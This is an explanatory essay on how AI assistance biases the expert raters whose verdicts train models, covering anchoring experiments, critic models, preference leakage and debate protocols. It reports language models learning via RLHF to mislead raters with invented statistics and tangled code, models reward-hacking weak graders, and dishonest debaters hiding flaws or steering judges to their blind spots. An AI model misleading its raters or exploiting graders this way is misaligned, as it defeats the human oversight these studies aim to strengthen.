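The most common method is to have people review the model's labels and correct the ones they disagree with. Reviewers get all of the model's help, but this does little to reduce the circularity because they see the model's answer before forming their own. The method can keep obvious mistakes out of the training data, but plausible ones get through and are recorded as human-approved. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that developers often feed the corrections back to the AI judge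 as examples. The judge then learns from verdicts it has already influenced.

If experts label *blind*, before they see any AI verdict, the model is trained on their unassisted verdicts. This prevents the assistant from influencing their judgement, but it also deprives them of any help. Dietz also warns that giving one number to a long answer is tiring, and that people apply different standards or change their own over time. Blind labels can therefore be poor even though they are independent of the model. For example, if a doctor's standard for thoroughness rises during the day, the model is trained on different scores for equally good answers.

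In Dietz's preferred method, people decide what a good answer should contain and the model searches for it. For the question about a blood thinner, doctors might require an answer to adjust the dose for poor kidney function, prefer it to mention follow-up blood tests, and penalise it for recommending the standard dose. Dietz calls these items *nuggets* and divides them into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". A model checks every answer against every nugget, and a formula combines the results into a score.

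In her prototype, experts look at answers from several anonymous systems in random order and highlight important passages or write notes. A model helps only after that, by turning a note into a clear question. The expert can edit the question and preview which answers it would match. The model is not allowed to propose its own criteria.

When experts write the criteria, the assistant has less influence over what counts as good but still helps with the most repetitive work. However, the experts lose its help in discovering what matters. If they don't know about an unfavourable trial, and none of the answers they read mentions it, they're unlikely to write a nugget for it. They can also adjust the nuggets' weights after seeing how the systems rank. This may catch mistakes, but it lets in the overall impressions that the nuggets were supposed to replace.

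The matching step also uses a model, so training on the scores still allows blind-spot selection. But each match is a narrow claim about whether a text contains a piece of information, so a person can check a sample of matches much more easily than a sample of overall scores. Dietz reports no trial with users, and it is not yet known whether experts produce better judgements with the tool.

### Recording a verdict before the help

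Developers could also have experts record a verdict on their own, then let them see the assistant's advice and revise the verdict. Experts still get all of the assistant's help, and developers get an unassisted verdict for comparison. But this takes more of the experts' time, and it doesn't remove the circularity if training uses only the revised verdict.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making a judgement before seeing an AI's advice protects people from bad advice. In the first experiment, 150 people read testimony about three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. The testimony in each case pointed clearly in one direction. A fictitious AI system's assessment agreed with the testimony in two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants gave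 their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them were right at that point, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group, so recording their own verdict first did little to protect them from the AI's error.

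Researchers can still use the record of first verdicts to see how many people abandoned a correct answer. Of the 74 people who judged the case before seeing the AI's mistake, 49 were right at first and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct verdict. A developer who saw only the final answers might have attributed the low score to a hard case.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this experiment as evidence that people usually agree blindly with an AI judge, but that claim is too strong. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. Another 67 ended up at "medium", so the bad advice more often made people unsure than convinced them. That uncertainty could be harder to notice in training data than outright agreement, because a middle score looks like careful judgement.

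Seeing the AI's assessment first helped participants in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who saw it first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. Blind labelling would have removed this benefit.

With both verdicts on file, a developer can measure how far each expert moved. If u is the unassisted verdict, a the assisted one and m the assistant's suggestion, the share of the distance covered is

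(a − u) / (m − u).

A doctor who starts at 0.5, sees a suggestion of 0.9 and ends at 0.8 has moved three-quarters of the way to the suggestion. This share corresponds to the weight w in the toy example of drift. On questions with known answers, the developer can compare the share for right and wrong suggestions. If it is the same for both, the expert isn't distinguishing between them, and the assisted verdicts add little to the model's own predictions.

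For questions without known answers, experts could name the fact that changed their mind. Someone could then check that fact in a source the assistant didn't supply, and the developer would train on the new verdict only if the fact was correct. Verdicts that the doctors changed after learning of the unfavourable trial would pass this check. The check wouldn't catch a briefing that was accurate but one-sided, because every fact in it would pass.

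All of this assumes that the first verdict is really independent of the model. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that an assistant's bias can persist after people stop using it. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI system gave the wrong answer whenever 60% of the cells were dark. Later, everyone classified samples alone. The third experiment, with 243 people, produced these error rates on the 60% samples:

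| Group | First phase | Later phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Had AI advice and a warning that AI can make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy for people who had never seen the AI's advice, but those who had seen it kept making the AI's mistake after the advice was removed. The warning barely helped while the advice was on screen. Once the advice was gone, the warned group's error rate no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never had advice, but it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group's either. The two earlier experiments give better evidence that warnings reduce these lingering errors.

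To detect such carry-over in a panel of doctors, a developer would have to compare the panel with doctors who have never used the assistant or, preferably, any other model with similar tendencies. Such doctors will become harder to find as more of the profession uses AI.

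## Raters who rely on answers and critiques the model wrote

The assistants in the annotation studies changed people's labels even though they hadn't been trained on those labels. Training can strengthen this influence because it reinforces whatever text earned good scores. This can happen even without a separate assistant, because a rater who has little time and reads a model's answer along with its argument for that answer gets most of their help from the argument.

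### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official *unit tests*, which run it on set inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average.

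The researchers trained two small models of the time, Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on arguments about reading-comprehension questions, and the other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' replies. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest official tests. This rule imitated human raters, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

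Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
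|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. For the run with Chatbot Arena votes, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of sudden shifts in trained models' behaviour, reports a change of −1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

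Raters' comments suggest that before training, the reading model often undermined itself, for instance by arguing for one answer and then the other. Afterwards, it kept to one side and backed it with selected quotations or invented statistics. The programs became more tangled, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first one. Raters spent slightly longer on each program after training, 558 seconds instead of 540, so they weren't putting in less effort.

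As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who compared models by approval could therefore have preferred a model that had learned to persuade over one that had learned to answer the reading questions more accurately.

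The reward stayed fixed throughout training, so this is a case of blind-spot selection. The raters gave their verdicts afterwards, so those verdicts didn't affect the model. But if a developer had fitted the next reward model to them, the next model would have inherited the raters' mistakes.

### Doubts about the experiment, and newer models

These figures are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives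 to mislead people.

The bugs concern how the models learned to write as they did. Presumably the raters still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so the study remains some evidence that such text can fool people, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces it. The correction covered only one experiment, so the others remain unconfirmed.

Newer models can still exploit a weak grader, though the best recent test had no human raters. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments. In each case, the grader came from the same model as the one being trained. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and its scores showed whether the work was really improving.

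The expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. At its best point, training with the weak grader gave Qwen only 8% of the gain it got from training directly on the expert's scores, and gave Haiku 39%. Ye and Benton then had the expert comment on fresh outputs at regular intervals and fine-tuned the grader on those comments. This gave Qwen about 80% of the gain from direct training with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and gave Haiku all of it with 10 times fewer.

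Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without its written reasons, were much easier to exploit. Rewriting the grader's instructions achieved at most about 35% of the gain from retraining it, and later rewrites added little. Ye and Benton also found the damage hard to reverse once the writer had learned to exploit the grader, which is a reason to consult experts early. Their expert judged the outputs without help from the model in training, so it provided an independent check that a human expert relying on that model's briefings might not.

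### A model that criticises its own summaries

Raters might resist a convincing wrong answer if they also read a critique of its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the model summarised the setting of a story about a king named Steve as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game.

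The method assumes that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. Arithmetic, one of the study's test tasks, shows why this may be true. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. Without help, a person has to redo the whole sum. If a critique marks the sixth digit from the right as wrong, the person only has to check that column and whether anything carries into it.

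Saunders and colleagues found that raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. They then had people write summaries with a deliberately misleading flaw, and raters who saw critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. The second result is valuable evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each summary without asking the model.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came from the model. They took about as many flaws from its critiques as unassisted raters found in total. If they reported 1.5 times as many flaws as unassisted raters, they found only about half as many on their own. This may be harmless where the model had already listed the flaws they would have found. But people who search less will miss more of what the list leaves out, as happened with the policy experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics.

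Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs, expecting that the critic would then know about any mistake the writer knew about. To see whether this knowledge reached the rater, they compared three abilities:

- producing a good answer
- recognising whether a finished answer has a flaw
- explaining the flaw in a critique that a person can check

They measured recognition by asking the model whether an answer had flaws and computing

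P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where each P is the probability the model gives to that reply. Suppose this score is 0.9 for a summary that gets a character's motive wrong, but the model's critique only complains about the summary's length. The model has detected that something is wrong, yet the rater learns nothing about the motive.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, the researchers found no clear trend of the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them narrowing as models grew. A critic can therefore leave out an important flaw even if nothing rewards the omission. Developers could also show raters the recognition score, so that they know where to look harder. But a score without a reason is hard to check, and some raters would probably defer to it.

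### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI later trained with human feedback to comment on problems in code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes by language models, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

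The critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, so they were outside the area the critic was trained on. This is a strong argument for giving raters AI help, since a model trained on the original ratings would have learned from those errors.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than critics alone and caught a similar number of real ones. The contractors therefore seem mostly to have filtered out false alarms. That makes the verdicts more accurate but adds little protection against bugs the critic misses.

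### Who rewards the critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, and CriticGPT's reward depended on how people judged the critique itself. Neither OpenAI system used direct reward, which would have favored critiques that left flaws out.

Raters can misjudge critiques as well as answers. A long list of plausible bugs may look like careful work, so rewarding a model for the critiques raters prefer can encourage it to report bugs that don't exist. Developers would have a better standard if they planted flaws and rewarded the critic for finding them, because they would already know those flaws were real. The critic might still do worse on natural mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

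In some of Saunders and colleagues' rounds of data collection, people judged the model's critiques of its own answers, so inherited error also remains possible.

Blind-spot selection continues even with an ideal reward for the critic, and invented flaws can make it worse. Suppose, for example, that 80% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. With the critic's help, raters approve 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. They approve only 80% of the correct answers, because the critic invents flaws in the rest. The answers with hidden errors are tidy and conventional, so the critic has less to object to.

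Each new model then learns to produce the answers that raters approved, in the same proportions. If raters approve correct answers at rate c and hidden errors at rate h, each round multiplies the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers by h/c, which here is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Hidden errors | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 74% |
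| 1 | 86% | 12% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 83% |

Accuracy improves at first because the obvious errors disappear, then falls below its starting point while approval keeps rising. If the critic invented no flaws and raters approved every correct answer, hidden errors would shrink to 4% after ten rounds. A contractor who filters out false alarms may therefore slow the spread of hidden errors without finding any of them. The filter helps only if false alarms occur more often on correct answers than on answers with hidden errors. If they occurred equally often on both, filtering them out wouldn't change h/c.

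### Using a different model

A developer could use a critic from another company so that it doesn't share the answering model's weights. This removes the carry-over that Chen and Pan observed in image generators. The critic may still not be independent, because many models learn from text that other models wrote.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models trained on a related model's output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

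The *preference leakage score* measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let W be the student's win rate with its teacher as judge and W′ its win rate with the rival student's teacher. The student's advantage is

(W − A) / A, where A = (W + W′) / 2,

and the score averages this over the two students. In a symmetrical case, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of contests under its own teacher and 38% under the other. Li and colleagues found that score for Mistral-7B students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini. They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data.

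| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Favouritism wasn't universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% for students based on Mistral and 1.7% for those based on Qwen. The average score also fell to 5.2% when the teachers chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them. That setup is closer to training on verdicts, so the larger figures probably overstate the problem for that kind of training.

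The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking them to flag conflicts of interest wouldn't work. Style caused part of the bias. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues cut the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples cut another measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

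Unrelated models can still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are with a variant of Cohen's kappa, the agreement measure Choi and colleagues used. In this variant, the agreement expected by chance is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, but yes-or-no questions are enough to show the idea.

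Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of all questions. The second model would still be a useful critic, but it would miss 55% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated.

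Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model higher than a Llama model (71% versus 67%), although the Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%).

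They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, switching to another company's critic will offer less protection as models improve. The study can't show that similarity causes judges to be lenient, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from critiques of a treatment plan.

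Differences between models can still be valuable. In another experiment, larger models trained on smaller models' labels gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. A developer choosing a critic should therefore test how often it catches the answering model's known errors. A critic that is less accurate overall could be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the answering model's.

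### How far AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on how strongly AI can influence people when used to persuade them. Hackenburg's team ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

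Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

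The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims per conversation fell from an average of about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

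These results are only indirect evidence about experts who check answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and participants had no particular reason to look for mistakes. The AI system had instructions to argue for one side, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a machine. By contrast, a doctor on a review panel knows where the briefing came from, can open the cited trials and is supposed to find errors.

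But access to sources and a reason to be accurate may not be enough to protect raters from a model's errors. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had both and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. For expert panels, the sensible precaution is to limit the number of claims in a briefing so that panelists have time to check them, although a shorter briefing may leave out a crucial trial.

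AI's effect on attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That limits the harm to voters, who may have months to reconsider, but does little to protect training, because an expert's score can enter the training data minutes after the expert reads the briefing. The model will learn from that score even if the expert later has doubts.

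## Debate between two copies of a model

OpenAI's critic models earned no reward for the verdicts they helped to produce. Debate restores that reward but makes two assistants compete for it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge alone.

Two copies of a model read the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the copy whose statements were more truthful and useful. The game is *zero-sum*, so one copy's gain is the other's loss. The copies improve by playing against each other, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

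If V is the probability that the judge picks the first copy, the copies' expected rewards are V and 1 − V, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines them in its formal version of the game. Let a and b be the two copies' statements. The single assistance term of the hospital loop then becomes two terms:

E[ V · ∇ log π(a) ] + E[ (1 − V) · ∇ log π(b) ].

The two copies' rewards always add up to 1, so a statement that persuades the judge raises one copy's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount. The model therefore can't raise the total by making the judge more generous. It could in the hospital loop, because a more lenient panel gave every answer a higher score.

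### A briefing with a missing trial

Suppose two copies of a model debate how to dose a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. The first copy recommends the standard dose and cites two trials that support it. The doctor judging the debate then thinks the standard dose is 80% likely to be right. The second copy recommends a lower dose and cites a third trial, in which patients with failing kidneys bled more often on the standard dose. The doctor's estimate drops to 30%.

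The first copy replies that this trial excluded patients as ill as this one, and the doctor goes back up to 55%. The second copy then quotes the trial's entry criteria, which include such patients. The doctor opens the published paper, finds the quoted sentence and declares the second copy the winner.

The doctor had to check one sentence instead of reading all the trials. In the hospital loop, training reinforced leaving out the unfavourable trial because doing so raised the score. In the debate, the copy that left it out lost, so training makes the omission less likely.

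The exchange worked because the doctor could open the paper, which neither copy had written. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Debate therefore still needs evidence from outside the model, but the judge only has to consult it on the point where the copies disagree.

Developers can check whether a debate has settled by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, the debate isn't working.

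### Why a lie should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make each new statement fit the known facts, while the opponent only has to show that one doesn't. If the claim holds, each copy does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question and ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the test covered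 misleading selection of evidence but not false statements.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised judge, replacing the person with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With enough rounds of debate, such a judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. One such problem is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

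Counting primes shows how debate lets a judge check a large claim by testing a single number. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob cannot win.

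The theorem assumes that the judge never errs on the final question, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger models should focus on learning, which the theorem leaves out. Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. It could also cycle between honesty and lying, because once both copies are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and lying would then win again.

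### What opposition cancels

A made-up calculation separates the kinds of error. Let the judge's log-odds for the correct answer be

e + s₁ − s₂ + m,

where e is the weight of the evidence, s₁ and s₂ are the persuasive effects of the copies arguing for and against the correct answer, and m is the judge's own leaning. Suppose e is 1 and each copy's rhetoric is worth 1.5.

| Situation | Log-odds | Chance that the judge is right |
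|---|---|---|
| One assistant argues for the wrong answer | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Both copies argue, and the judge has no leaning | 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Both copies argue, and the judge leans the wrong way by 2 | 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Both copies argue, but neither knows the decisive evidence | 0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 50% |

If the two copies argue equally well, debate cancels the influence of arguing skill on the judge's verdict. It doesn't correct a mistake the judge would make regardless of who was arguing, or bring in a trial that neither copy has information about.

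Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But identical weights make both copies more likely to miss the same thing. A different model might notice more, though Goel and colleagues found that even models from different companies make similar mistakes.

A judge's leaning may come from *belief bias*, the tendency to rate arguments by whether their conclusions fit what one already believes. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers encouraging evidence about people. It took account of what judges believed before a debate, so that prior knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debating. Human judges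 who began with low confidence gained more from the debate. When weaker language models judged, the effects ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

Debate also follows one line of argument at a time, but many judgements depend on weighing several. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail on tasks without clear answers because it can't properly combine correlated evidence. For example, five trials from one laboratory may all share a faulty measurement.

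### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that the claim is false. But Alice divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to choose an interval that does contain one, and no known method finds such factors quickly. So Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't show the judge which step of her argument is false.

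*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. If Alice named the right direction, she earns a reward that depends on how far off Bob was.

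Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten further subclaims in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, for some small number ρ. Suppose Alice claims that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies (one-sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If only 50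 of 99 studies supported the drug, an error in any one of those 50 could overturn the majority, so ρ would be 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover. They corrected the main theorem after finding a mistake in their first definition of stability.

The guarantees may be hard to use in training. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate of depth d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that payoff is about 0.0002, while the largest single reward is about 1, so ordinary noise in training could easily hide it.

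*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol in which Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he can show this, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. In the drug example, if Alice's claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies said to support it must be wrong or misreported, so each pick has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her.

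With three levels of such claims, one debate would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking every branch of three levels of 99 studies would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only obtain human judgements and has no information about how people reach them.

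### Questions that the judge gets wrong

These proofs rely on the human judgements at the end of the debate. Theorists model the person as an *oracle*, a source that answers any question. Asking the same question repeatedly can average out random mistakes, but not a misconception, which produces the same wrong answer every time.

A more realistic assumption is that the oracle is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The debates could still fail at a rate much higher than ε, because the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose a doctor is right about 99% of ordinary questions on drugs but wrong about how one antibiotic affects blood thinners. A copy that learns this can win by steering each suitable debate towards that antibiotic, so nearly all the questions that decide those debates could be among the 1% that the doctor gets wrong.

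Researchers have proposed a change to the rules that tolerates such errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Before they start, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate calls for the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. The rule may mark at most a share ε of all questions, so Bob can't overrule the judge everywhere.

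Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten of them. If Alice's case depends on one judgement, he marks that question and wins. If it depends on a majority of 30 judgements that all favour her, he can reverse only ten, and she still wins 20 to 10. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors on any share ε of the questions.

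A complete list of marked questions would be far too long for Bob to write out. Developers could instead save a copy of him at the start and ask it about each question as it comes up, restoring the saved state every time. They would test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would need to have worked out a good rule in advance, which may be very difficult.

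The method also depends on which questions count towards ε. Developers can record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, but people may be much less reliable on those than on ordinary ones. Without known answers, nobody can directly measure how often the judge is wrong. Developers could pay larger teams of experts to spend longer on a sample of the questions and see how often their answers differ from the judge's. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but that would base ε on what is useful rather than on how often people err.

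The protocol could also withhold correct answers to narrow questions. Only a few of all possible medical questions concern a particular rare drug interaction, so Bob could mark every one of them and defeat a true claim about it. In medicine, withholding a correct answer is usually safer than approving a wrong one, but it makes the system less useful.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The doctors in the hospital loop received this kind of one-sided advice. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judges often couldn't see the text under discussion, so some of debate's advantage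 may have come from a second model quoting it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both features in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. In debates, a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the full question and answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

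The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for spotting correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approves everything scores badly. The table also shows the share of all cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Wrong approvals, answer only | With one-sided advice | With debate | Macro-F1, debate minus one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
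| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | +1.4 (not significant) |
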